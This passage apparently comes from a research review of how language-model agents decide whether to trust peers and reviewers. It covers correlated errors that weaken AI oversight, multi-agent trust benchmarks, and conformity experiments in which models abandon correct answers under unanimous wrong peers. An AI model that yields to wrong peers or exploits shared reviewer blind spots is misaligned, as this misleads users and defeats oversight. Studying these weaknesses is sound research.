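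More accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found this among 130 models, using a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy and comparing only models from different developers. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with about 5 points more agreement on wrong answers, more than the effect of a shared developer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is expected even among sensible forecasters, since two who give an event 60 percent will be wrong by the same amount if it doesn't happen.

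Reviewers' errors can overlap heavily on difficult questions even when the reviewers share no quirk. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had several copies of a model judge the same teammate in the card game Hanabi, and counted how often three copies were all wrong. Differences in difficulty alone predicted 4 to 11 times as many joint failures as would be expected if the copies' errors were independent. For Anthropic's Opus 5.5, joint failures were 1.66 times as common as difficulty predicted, but Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini showed no such excess. Reviewers built on different models would remove the excess but not the joint failures that come from difficulty.

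Following the majority can lower accuracy considerably. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98 percent of questions. A receiver that counted votes would often have abandoned a correct answer because several models shared a misconception.

### Judging a peer by whether it agrees

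A receiver often can't find out who was right in earlier disputes, but it can still compare the peer's claims with its own beliefs and trust the peer more when they match. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) call this expectation-based updating in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, in contrast to outcome-based updating, which relies on a track record.

Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) gives a model in which this inference is sound. A source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, and the listener doesn't know which. Suppose the coding agent considers both equally likely, and a random source would endorse any given claim half of the time. If the reviewer makes a claim that the agent already thinks is 90 percent likely, the chance that the reviewer is reliable rises from 50 to 64 percent. If the agent had thought the claim only 10 percent likely,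 the chance that the reviewer is reliable would fall to 17 percent, but the agent's belief in the claim would still rise from 10 to 25 percent.

Agreement can be evidence that a reviewer is reliable because a reliable source tends to say true things, and an agent that is usually right tends to agree with them. This holds when the agent's beliefs are better than chance and the reviewer reached its answer separately. Agreement is misleading when the two share errors. Suppose a receiver is right on 80 percent of two-option questions. A perfect peer would agree with it only 80 percent of the time, since it would disagree whenever the receiver was wrong. The peer in the second row of the table above, which is as accurate as the receiver and shares most of its errors, would agree 92 percent of the time. A receiver that ranked peers by agreement would therefore rank this peer above the perfect one.

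A wrong correction is also more persuasive when the receiver is prone to the same error. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two sources that are wrong equally often, where one makes random mistakes and the other makes mistakes like the receiver's own. If the receiver more readily adopts wrong answers that it already finds plausible, it will adopt more errors from the source that resembles it. This is a mathematical result, and it holds even if the receiver applies the same rule to both sources and has no preference for similar peers.

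Expectation-based updating can also entrench an early mistake. An agent that believes something false will regard accurate peers as unreliable and give less weight to the evidence that would correct it. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated groups of 30 to 90 simple Bayesian agents that had to work out whether a single claim was true. Some adjusted their trust by expectation, while others always assumed that a source was right 66 percent of the time. The adjustment made little difference to accuracy, but it made groups more likely to polarise, with some members almost certain the claim was true and others almost certain it was false. This happened even among agents that never communicated and received evidence only from the world. Communication increased polarisation further, especially in larger groups.

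O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, found a similar effect among agents that shared honest experimental results. Each agent chose between an action known to succeed half the time and a new one that was slightly better, and could see everyone's results. The agents gave less weight to results from others whose beliefs differed from their own. In one example, two agents start 60 and 30 percent confident that the new action is better. The more confident agent tries it ten times and succeeds seven times. Its confidence rises to 88 percent, but the sceptic partly discounts the result and only reaches 45. The gap has grown from 30 points to 43, so the sceptic will discount the other agent's next result even more.

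Without this discounting, every group reached a consensus, usually the right one. With it, half of the simulations across all settings tried ended in lasting disagreement, 40 percent in a true consensus and 10 percent in a false one. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, since they depend on the settings. Disagreement lasted only when agents ignored those who disagreed with them strongly enough. When agents gave every result at least some weight, the groups eventually agreed, but took two or three times as long on average.

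All the agents in that model were honest and competent, so distrust could only do harm. In a group with a careless or hostile agent, some distrust may protect the others. The two positions are therefore compatible. An agent can use agreement as evidence about a stranger when no outcomes are available, but the evidence is weaker the more errors the two share. An agent that relies on agreement repeatedly may also lose the ability to discover its own errors.

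### What counts as favouritism

A receiver may have good or bad reasons for accepting more corrections from peers similar to itself. Economists face a comparable problem when they try to explain why an employer treats equally qualified applicants from two groups differently. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) describes the two usual explanations. In taste-based discrimination, the employer is averse to one group and holds its members to a higher standard. In statistical discrimination, the employer can't observe an individual's productivity and relies on a correct belief about the group's average. The paper adds a third explanation, in which the employer relies on a belief about the group that is sincere but false.

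In a hiring experiment, participants acting as employers offered American workers lower wages than Indian workers, although the two groups had done equally well on the task. When asked, the employers wrongly predicted that the Americans would do much worse, and this mistake explained most of the wage gap. Someone who looked only at wages and performance would have attributed the gap to a dislike of Americans.

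For a receiver, the counterpart of the employer's standard is the probability that it requires before it accepts a correction. A taste for similar peers means only that it requires less from them, and implies no feelings. In the four-option example, suppose the receiver accepts a correction from a peer built on its own model and rejects the same correction from an unrelated peer, whose reliability is 0.6 and which it judges correctly. The same behaviour can have three causes:

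| Cause | Similar peer's true reliability | Receiver's estimate | Is the extra acceptance favouritism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief | 0.8 | 0.8 | No, B really is the better answer |
| False belief | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes, through a mistaken estimate |
| Taste | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes, through a lower standard |

Favouritism is the difference between two gaps, both measured on corrections with the same content and stakes. The first gap is the share of corrections the receiver accepts from similar peers minus the share it accepts from dissimilar peers. The second is what that gap would be if the receiver knew each peer's true reliability and how far the peer's errors overlap with its own, and applied one standard to everyone. For example, if a receiver accepts 60 percent of corrections from similar peers and 45 percent from dissimilar ones, but would accept 50 and 45 percent under those conditions,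 the gaps are 15 and 5 points, so favouritism accounts for 10 points. A negative result would mean that the receiver was biased against similar peers.

The comparison has to account for the overlap because it changes how much weight a correction deserves. A receiver that treats three copies of its own model as three independent reviewers accepts too many of their joint corrections, even if it knows exactly how reliable each copy is.

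A false belief can also be reasonable at first, for example when a receiver gives a new peer extra initial trust because of its maker's other agents. Bohren and colleagues suggest supplying credible information to distinguish mistaken beliefs from aversion. When they told the employers how each group had performed on average, wage offers moved in the direction that corrected the mistake. Likewise, a receiver that favours a similar peer because of a false belief should stop once it sees both peers' records, whereas one that holds similar peers to a lower standard would continue. This test works only if the receiver can use track records, because an agent that ignores them would also continue.

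## Whether language-model agents learn whom to trust

A language model usually has only text describing its peers' past actions, and nobody can directly observe the rule it uses to turn that text into a decision. Researchers therefore change the history described in the text and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

A language-model agent may misjudge how reliable a peer is, or it may judge correctly but fail to use that judgment when deciding whether to accept a correction. For example, a coding agent might accurately report that its reviewer was right on eight out of ten corrections, yet reject the next one because its own explanation sounds better. A longer record of the peer's corrections would improve a poor estimate of reliability, but it wouldn't help an agent that ignores accurate estimates.

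### Working out which peer is reliable

*Epistemic Context Learning* describes a quiz in which a model sees five past questions with the answers four named peers gave, followed by a new question. The past answers are not marked as right or wrong. In the adversarial version, one peer has always been right, while the other three have always been wrong and can argue persuasively for their wrong answers.

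The researchers asked each model to name the most trustworthy peer based only on the past questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash picked the right peer at least 93 percent of the time. Of two small models trained on this task, Qwen 3-4B was right 97 to 99 percent of the time and Qwen 3-8B 82 to 87 percent. On GPQA, which has very hard science questions, the three larger models were right 85 to 92.5 percent of the time and the two small ones only 40 to 52.5 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The test sets had just 90 and 40 questions, respectively, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

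A model that knows which past answers were right can easily tell the peers' records apart, since five right answers out of five give a beta score of 0.86 and none out of five gives 0.14. Without marked answers, this is harder because the model has to judge its peers by whether they agree with what it already believes, which is the expectation-based updating described earlier. Only one peer was ever right, so a model that is sure of the answer to a single past question can identify that peer, but a small model may not be sure of any answer on GPQA.

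In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) built KAIROS, a benchmark that varies this agreement directly. They first ask a model each question on its own and record its answer and confidence. They then ask the question again as a round in a quiz contest. The prompt includes earlier rounds, in which a peer agreed with the model's own answers 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the time. The 2025 version calls this share the peer's trust level. The final version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2026), calls it rapport and treats its influence as a bias.

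Rapport is different from reliability, because a peer with full rapport has repeated any mistakes the model made. A model that follows high-rapport peers may be treating agreement as evidence of accuracy, or it may favour peers that resemble it. Distinguishing these explanations requires experiments that vary a peer's similarity to the model independently of the peer's past accuracy.

In the new round, each peer randomly repeats the model's original answer or acts as a "hard" or "easy" opponent. If the model was right, a hard opponent gives the wrong option the model finds most plausible, and an easy opponent gives the least plausible one. If the model was wrong, a hard opponent gives another plausible wrong answer, and an easy opponent gives the right one. Song and colleagues can then calculate the model's resistance and its receptivity, the latter of which they call utility.

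Song and colleagues report that models typically lose more right answers under peer influence than they gain from peers' corrections. The benchmark's design contributes to this, because two of the three roles push a model towards an error when it is right, but only one offers the right answer when it is wrong. A model could therefore lose accuracy even if it judged each message reasonably well. This problem affects comparisons between models less, and Song and colleagues found that larger models resisted social influence better than smaller ones. *Epistemic Context Learning*, which shares several authors with KAIROS, summarises the benchmark as showing that models struggle to tell reliable peers from misleading ones even after rapport has formed.

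### Using the record once the peers have answered

A model that can name the reliable peer may still ignore the peers' past records once it sees their new answers. *Epistemic Context Learning* tested this with two models of about three billion parameters, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. Each model had two peers, one always right and one always wrong. The researchers trained the models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They rewarded only correct final answers.

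They then changed the test in two ways. The first change swapped the peers' behaviour on the new question, so the peer with the perfect record was wrong and the other peer was right. In the second, both peers were wrong. The table gives the trained Qwen model's accuracy in percent.

| Questions and what the peers showed | Ordinary test | Behaviour swapped | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, answers only | 73.0 | 62.2 | 5.4 |
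| Maths, answers and reasoning | 86.5 | 81.1 | 48.7 |
| Code, answers only | 75.7 | 67.6 | 12.2 |
| Code, answers and reasoning | 86.5 | 89.2 | 32.4 |

The swap should have sharply lowered the accuracy of a receiver that followed the record, but it made little difference when the peers showed their reasoning. Giving the record little weight may have been sensible in that case, because the model could compare the arguments and pick the sounder one. The answers-only results are more informative, because the model had only the record and its own knowledge to go on, yet the swap lowered its accuracy by only 8 to 11 points.

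When both peers were wrong, the model did far worse than a version trained without peers, which got about 64 percent on both subjects. *Epistemic Context Learning* attributes this to conformity. But on every training question, one of the two peers had been right, so the model learned that the correct answer was always one of the two offered. The poor result shows how strongly it had learned this, and is weaker evidence of how a model would treat two unfamiliar agents.

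The proposed remedy has the model assess its peers before it sees their current answers. The model first reads only the history and summarizes how reliable each peer has been. It then receives the new question, the peers' answers, and the summary in place of the history. On the code questions with answers only, this raised the untrained Qwen model's score from 50.0 to 75.7 percent and the untrained Llama model's from 37.8 to 63.5 percent. The model had no new information, so the gain came from separating the two tasks.

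Training can also reward each stage separately. At the end of stage one, the model names the most trustworthy peer and receives a "peer recognition reward" of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In stage two, it still receives a reward for the right final answer. On maths questions with visible reasoning, the Qwen model reached 86.5 percent with ordinary one-stage training, 94.6 percent with two stages and a reward only for the final answer, and 100 percent when stage one had its own reward. When only answers were visible, the figures were 73.0, 75.7 and 81.1 percent.

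Separating the stages matters because in one-stage training the same reward lowered accuracy on answers-only maths from 73.0 to 62.2 percent. According to *Epistemic Context Learning*, the model learned to earn the reward from cues in the current answers without studying the past ones. The first stage of the new method includes no current answers, so the model cannot use those cues.

Larger models benefited from the two stages without any training. In the adversarial quiz on MMLU-Pro with answers only, accuracy rose from 84.4 to 96.7 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 83.3 to 92.2 percent for DeepSeek V3.2, but only from 84.4 to 85.6 percent for GPT-5-mini. The baseline for these models included no history, so the gains combine the benefit of having the record with the benefit of reading it separately. The evidence that models neglect a record when it appears alongside the current answers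 therefore comes from the two 3-billion-parameter models.

The gains were smaller, and sometimes negative, in a more natural quiz where the peers were four different models, all trying to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Flash was always the strong peer. When it was also the receiver, knowing which peer to trust helped little because that peer was a copy of itself.

A model that uses the record can also rely on it too much. The researchers repeated the swap with the two-stage method, so that a peer with a perfect record suddenly gave wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 96.7 to 46.7 percent, far below the 85.6 percent it got without any peers. It had abandoned many correct answers that it would have found alone. GPT-5-mini, which had gained almost nothing from the record, fell only from 85.6 to 81.1 percent.

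Five right answers aren't enough to justify that much deference. Under Bayes' rule, the receiver would weigh the peer's record against its own reasons, but in stage two the model had no answer of its own to weigh. When the researchers added the model's own answer to the prompt, models did better on a quiz in which every peer was wrong. On GPQA with answers only, DeepSeek V3.2's score rose from 45 to 65 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 35 to 55, but both still did worse than they would have alone.

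KAIROS offers more evidence on training, though it doesn't separate the two steps. Song and colleagues tried prompts that encouraged independence or reflection, fine-tuning on correct answers, and several forms of GRPO. GRPO gave the best overall results when the training prompts included peers and their history, the reward depended only on the final answer, and the model could reason in any form. But it made models less robust than before training.

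Robustness here means the relative change in accuracy between answering alone and answering among peers. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 50 to 66 percent alone and from 47 to 60 percent among peers. Its accuracy among peers has risen by 13 points, but its relative drop from answering among peers has grown from 6 to 9 percent. The final version is more favourable to this training. Song and colleagues conclude that carefully configured GRPO improves both robustness and performance in smaller models, and that larger models benefit from prompting. Neither result shows that the models learned to use their peers' histories, since the 3-billion-parameter models also became more accurate among peers while mostly ignoring those histories.

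### What an agent pays to check a teammate

A quiz shows which answer a model adopts, but doesn't let the model pay to check a peer. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses a game in which checking costs money and misplaced trust can be fatal. Four agents need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each has an arithmetic puzzle that yields one part. For the other parts, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

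In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or offer a password. The right password frees all survivors, who keep their remaining coins, but a wrong one kills the agent that offered it. If no agent offers a password, the game eliminates an agent at random.

Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, was a script whose answers Chen could make right or wrong. Nobody told the other three when D was wrong, so they had to infer it from conflicting answers to D's puzzle or from the death of a teammate who had volunteered a password.

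Models differ greatly in how much they check strangers, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. Chen counted it as trust when a model checked less than its memoryless version did. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong only in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
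| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable D, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini, which checked little to begin with, cut its checking by about 40 percent, but Chen's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether that drop is statistically significant.

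These totals include checks on every teammate, and often few of them are checks on D. Without memory, GPT-5.1 aimed only 7 percent of its checks at D, about 0.2 per game, so nearly all of the drop in its checks came from checking the other copies of itself less. Part of what Chen calls trust in a proven partner may be growing confidence in the whole team.

The last two columns give better evidence that D's record matters, because they differ mainly in whether D failed in the first game. After that failure, GPT-5.1 checked almost three times as much in the later games as it did with a flawless D, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked over four times as much. GPT-5.4-mini doubled its checks, so it responds to a bad record even if it responds little to a good one. Chen reports that checking after the early failure settled well above its level with a reliable partner, but Sonnet's two figures are the same.

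The agents could also lose trust they had already formed. When D was right for three games and then wrong twice, Sonnet averaged 2.87 checks per game and Opus 2.51, compared with 2.20 and 1.33 when D was always right.

The models also differed in whom they checked. After D's early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48 percent of its checks at D, up from 7 percent at baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed 28 percent, up from 3 percent. Opus and Sonnet stayed at about a quarter, no more than an even split among teammates would give D, so most of their checks went to teammates that had never failed.

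Recovery depended on how the failures were spaced. Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its later checks at D when D had failed in games 1 and 2, but 24 percent when D had failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53 and 37 percent. A beta score without forgetting would be the same for both records, and one with forgetting would penalise the later failure more heavily, so neither rule predicts this. Chen suggests that the agents carry their memory as a compressed story, in which two failures in a row become "D is unreliable" and two scattered ones don't. Total checking hardly differed between the two schedules, so the spacing mainly changed which agents these models checked.

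GPT-5.1 ended with the most coins under all six failure schedules, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the fewest. In the schedules with failures, 99 percent of the deaths among Flash's agents came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. The ranking depends on the game punishing hesitation, and might reverse in a game where a wrong password killed the whole team. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, and Chen ran each model only five times with a reliable D and ten times with each failing version of D.

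### Checking often and checking well

Chen's baseline shows whether a model checks less than it used to, but not how much it should check. Chu and Huang calculated the best action at every point in 324 collaborations with three decisions each. The prompt states how likely a partner is to succeed, how its reliability may change and the cost of each option, so a program can go through every possible course of events and find the action with the lowest expected total cost.

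In one scenario, a partner can do a small job of type X, then a job of type Y, then a final job of type X. For each type, the partner is either good, with a 90 percent success rate, or weak, with a 30 percent success rate. It has a 70 percent chance of being good at each type, independently of the other. The model can delegate a job, which is free and shows whether the partner succeeds, or buy a backup, which guarantees the job but reveals nothing about the partner. For the three jobs in order, a failure costs 4, 8 and 12, and a backup costs 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. After the first job, a software change has a 40 percent chance of replacing the partner's skill at X with a fresh draw that is equally likely to be good or weak.

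The partner's chance of success on the first job is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.72. Delegating therefore loses 4 × 0.28 = 1.12 on average, which is less than the backup's 1.8. The calculation for the last job depends on what happened on the first:

| | First job succeeded | First job failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the partner is good at X | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| The same chance after the software change | 0.725 | 0.35 |
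| Chance of success on the last job | 0.735 | 0.51 |
| Average loss from delegating it | 3.18 | 5.88 |
| Best choice, if a backup costs 3.5 | Delegate | Buy the backup |

The result of the Y job should make no difference, because skill at Y doesn't predict skill at X. Delegating the first job gives an expected total of 6.63, compared with 7.54 for starting with a backup. About 0.23 of the difference comes from what the model learns about the partner.

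Chu and Huang tested seven models. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model made the best choice at all three stages, and results from groups of scenarios that test particular skills.

| Model | All three choices best | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Worthwhile tests bought (of 42) | Chose to learn through work (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 42 | 15 |
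| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 38 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 36 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 36 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 38 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 30 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 33 | 3 |

Some of the errors are formatting failures, because an unreadable response counts as wrong and ends the scenario. Most of these failures came from DeepSeek and Qwen.

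Sonnet bought tests almost regardless of whether they were worth the price. It bought the right test in 38 of the 42 cases where testing was worthwhile, but it also bought a test in 29 of the 32 cases where testing was a waste. Sonnet would therefore seem careful if judged only by how often it tested.

A test that reveals something can still be a waste if it costs more than it saves. In one scenario, testing a source cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046 on average, yet every model except Sol bought the test. Of the 108 needless tests that the seven models bought, 61 couldn't have reduced later losses at all.

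Sonnet also missed information that it could have gained by dividing the work differently. In one route-planning scenario, it could rely on one adviser, at an expected immediate cost of 1.860, or reserve routes from two, at 1.837. Relying on one would show whether that adviser was any good, while reserving both would show only that at least one route had worked. Sonnet chose the pair, although its expected cost over the three rounds was higher, at 9.28 compared with 8.68 for the single adviser. In all seven scenarios like this one, Sonnet chose the option with the lower immediate cost, yet in all seven matching scenarios that offered the information as an explicit audit, it bought the audit.

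Models can also respond to evidence in the right direction and still choose badly. Chu and Huang showed each model 36 pairs of histories and asked for the next decision. Sonnet correctly changed or kept its choice in all 36 pairs, but both of its choices were the best available in only 31. In one pair, the best choice was to keep a basic contract after a partner's success and move to a more expensive contract that rewards effort after a failure. Sonnet chose the more expensive contract after success and a guaranteed one after failure. It correctly trusted the partner more after the success, but was too cautious both times. A researcher who measured only whether trust rises after success would have missed this error.

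Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities in 24 scenarios to test how much of the trouble came from estimating the partner's state. If poor estimates were the only problem, the mistakes should have disappeared. GPT-6 Luna corrected four wrong decisions but got three wrong that it had previously got right. Haiku corrected six but got five others wrong that it had previously got right. Qwen improved on eight decisions and did worse on none, though six of those eight involved an unreadable response. The numbers are small, but they indicate that some models choose badly even when given the exact probabilities.

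The benchmark makes estimation easier than it would be with a real peer, because the prompt states the partner's possible success rates and how they can change. A coding agent wouldn't be told that its reviewer is right either 90 or 30 percent of the time, or that a software update has a 40 percent chance of resetting the reviewer's skill. It would have to infer this from a short history in which some outcomes are missing. Sol's score shows that it can act well on stated probabilities in a three-step task, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it could work out those probabilities from a reviewer's past corrections.

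## What agents do when a peer contradicts them

In 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch reported that people often give up a correct judgment when a unanimous group contradicts it. Researchers now run much the same experiment on language models. The model answers a question alone, reads the answers of several peers, and then answers again. The researcher usually writes the peers' answers, such as "I believe it is A", and so controls how many peers there are, what they say and whether they are right.

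BenchForm (Weng, Chen and Wang, ICLR 2025) is an early benchmark of this kind. It tested models with peers that were right and peers that were wrong, and included two prompts meant to make models more independent. Later studies kept the design but changed the comparison. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) also tried both prompts on models whose peers were right, to see how many good corrections the prompts would make them reject. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) measured the effects of right and wrong peers from the same baseline.

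The two newer designs differ in whether the model can see its first answer, and this affects the results. Qu and colleagues leave that answer in the conversation. Hussain and Nielbo use a fresh prompt that contains only the question and the peers' answers, so the model has no visible answer to defend.

### Right answers lost and wrong answers fixed

Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on three sets of questions: GPQA, MMLU (an easier version of the MMLU-Pro exam) and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without giving answer options. Each model first answered alone. On questions it got right, four peers then all gave the same wrong answer, and on questions it got wrong, four peers gave the right one.

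| Average of 23 models | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers replaced by the peers' wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Right answers kept (Resistance) | 75.3% | 41.1% | 20.0% |
| Wrong answers replaced by the peers' right answer (Receptivity) | 59.1% | 70.0% | 95.1% |

The first two rows don't add up to 100 because models sometimes gave a third answer or none. But when models abandoned a right answer, they switched to the peers' answer 84 to 89 percent of the time. If the longer prompt had merely confused the models, their new answers would have been more varied.

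Resistance to wrong peers is misleading as the only measure on SimpleQA. The average model answers only about 9 of 100 SimpleQA questions correctly by itself. It would lose 6 or 7 of those if its peers were unanimously wrong, but gain about 86 if they were unanimously right. A model with such low accuracy has good reason to defer, and an instruction that made it resist its peers could lose far more correct answers than it saved.

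The models varied widely in how often they gave way to wrong peers. On MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat gave up 1.8 percent of its right answers, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat gave up 83.7 percent. A model's size didn't predict how easily it gave way, but its accuracy did. More accurate models kept more of their right answers on MMLU and GPQA, but they also accepted fewer right corrections. Averaged over all 23 models, higher accuracy on an MMLU subject went with fewer right answers overturned by wrong peers in that subject (a correlation of −0.92).

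Some of the right answers that models gave up were lucky guesses, which they had no basis for keeping. To reduce the effect of these guesses, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at right answers that a model had kept when a single wrong peer disagreed. When four wrong peers disagreed, models still gave up 14.7 percent of these answers on MMLU and 34.4 percent on GPQA.

### The cost of telling an agent to stand firm

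Hussain and Nielbo then compared five ways of making models more independent. Empowered Persona, from BenchForm, tells the model that it is a confident expert who shouldn't defer to others just because they agree with each other. Reflection, also from BenchForm, tells it to reconsider the question on its own merits. Question Distillation tells it to ignore how the other assistants framed their answers. Devil's Advocate leaves the instructions unchanged and has one of the four peers give a different wrong answer. Anchored Reconsideration, which Hussain and Nielbo wrote, tells the model to change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason that the peers are right. In all five, the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

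| Effect on MMLU, in percentage points | Resistance | Receptivity | Worthwhile if the receiver is right in more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | 71% of disputes |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | 53% |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | 68% |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | 69% |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | 66% |

The last column follows from the other two. Consider only disputes in which either the receiver or its unanimous peers are right, and let w be the share in which the receiver is right. Per hundred disputes, Reflection saves 7.9w correct answers and loses 15.3(1 − w), so it improves accuracy only if w is greater than 15.3/23.2, or about 66 percent. On SimpleQA, where Reflection gained 10.0 points and lost 8.0, the threshold is only 44 percent, but a model that knows 9 percent of the answers will rarely be right in that many disputes.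 If its errors were independent of its peers', it would exceed the threshold only if their shared answer were right less than about 11 percent of the time.

When Hussain and Nielbo plotted Resistance against Receptivity, the averages for the five methods and the plain prompt fell close to a downward-sloping line on each set of questions. They call this line the Resistance–Receptivity frontier. On MMLU, a method gained roughly half a point of Resistance for each point of Receptivity it lost. The slope was also negative within 22 of the 23 individual models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other two sets, which is evidence that the pattern in the six averages is not just chance.

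The trade-off arises because peers use the same wording and agree just as completely whether they are right or wrong. An instruction to rely less on peers therefore lowers the weight the model gives their answer in both cases. Even Anchored Reconsideration, which asks for a specific reason, gives the model no new way to find one. A coding agent under a similar instruction would keep more of its working fixes when a reviewer objects, but also more of its broken ones.

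### When reasoning first helps

A sixth method lets the model work through the question step by step after seeing the peers' answers but before giving its own. Unlike the other methods, this can produce a derivation that doesn't depend on the peers. If that derivation usually leads to the right answer, it will tend to contradict wrong peers and support right ones.

Reasoning helped on questions whose answers a model can derive. Hussain and Nielbo divided MMLU's 57 subjects into 20 where a student could usually work out the answer, such as algebra, physics and accounting, and 37 that mostly require remembering facts. On the 20 subjects, reasoning raised Resistance from 70.7 to 77.9 percent and Receptivity from 62.9 to 72.5 percent. On the other 37, Resistance rose by less than a point and Receptivity fell by about one.

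They made this division after seeing that reasoning helped on MMLU but not on the other sets, so they could have drawn it to fit the result. To check, they gave the written criterion to a rater who knew nothing about the study, and the rater classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. The gain in Receptivity is still uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

On SimpleQA, reasoning raised Resistance by 5.9 points but lowered Receptivity by 7.3, a tradeoff similar to that of the other methods. Thinking longer doesn't help a model recall a date it never learned. On GPQA, Resistance rose by 4.7 points and Receptivity fell by 10.0. Many GPQA answers can be derived, but these models got only 37 percent of the questions right, so their derivations were often wrong and gave them a reason to reject a good correction.

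Qu and colleagues also tested step-by-step reasoning on four small models (7 to 9 billion parameters), each facing six peers. When all the peers were wrong, the models gave up 36.5 percent of their right answers with reasoning, compared with 63.9 percent without it. When all the peers were right, the models fixed 32.5 percent of their wrong answers with reasoning, compared with 52.7 percent without it. Several of the tasks were logic puzzles whose answers can be worked out, so the subject matter can't fully explain why Receptivity fell here but rose in the other study.

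One possible cause is the timing of the reasoning. Qu and colleagues had the models reason both before and after seeing their peers' answers, and the first reasoning stayed in the conversation. When every peer had the right answer, models kept their original wrong answer 50 percent of the time with reasoning and 27 percent without it. The first round of reasoning may have given them an argument for the wrong answer that they could repeat. The small models may also have reasoned poorly both times. Nobody has yet varied only the timing while keeping the models and questions the same.

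Qu and colleagues also tested asking the model to reflect after its second answer, and it often went back to its first. This undid 48 percent of the changes that had made an answer wrong, but also 30 percent of the changes that had made one right.

### Whether models are easier to mislead than to correct

In their main experiment, Qu and colleagues compared unanimous groups of six peers with a divided baseline group, in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. With the divided group, models abandoned 15.6 percent of their right answers and corrected 32.7 percent of their wrong ones. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, models abandoned 62.9 percent of their right answers, an increase of 47 points. When all six agreed on the right answer, models corrected 51.5 percent of their wrong answers, an increase of only 19 points. Qu and colleagues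 conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

They acknowledge that the two rates come from different questions. The questions a model first got wrong are probably harder, so a bare answer from peers may be less convincing on them.

The choice of baseline also widens the gap. In the divided group, the right answer already had more support than any other, so fewer right answers were lost and more wrong ones were fixed. Making the group unanimously right therefore changed less than making it unanimously wrong. The way of counting matters too, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a wrong answer improves only if it changes to the right one. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B changed 44 percent of their answers even when all six peers said they had no idea, and such random changes do much more harm than good.

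A better comparison uses only the questions that models first got wrong. When the peers agreed on the right answer, models adopted it 53 percent of the time. When the peers agreed on a wrong answer, models switched to it 57 percent of the time, excluding cases where the model had already chosen that answer. This is a milder result than the headline, but it still means that on questions they couldn't answer alone, these models followed wrong peers at least as readily as right ones.

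The pattern has exceptions. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, giving up 95.5 percent of its right answers and fixing 98.2 percent of its wrong ones. Hussain and Nielbo's larger models accepted right corrections considerably more often than wrong ones on all three sets of questions. Those models couldn't see their first answers, which may have made wrong ones easier to drop.

### Wrong drafts that come with reasons

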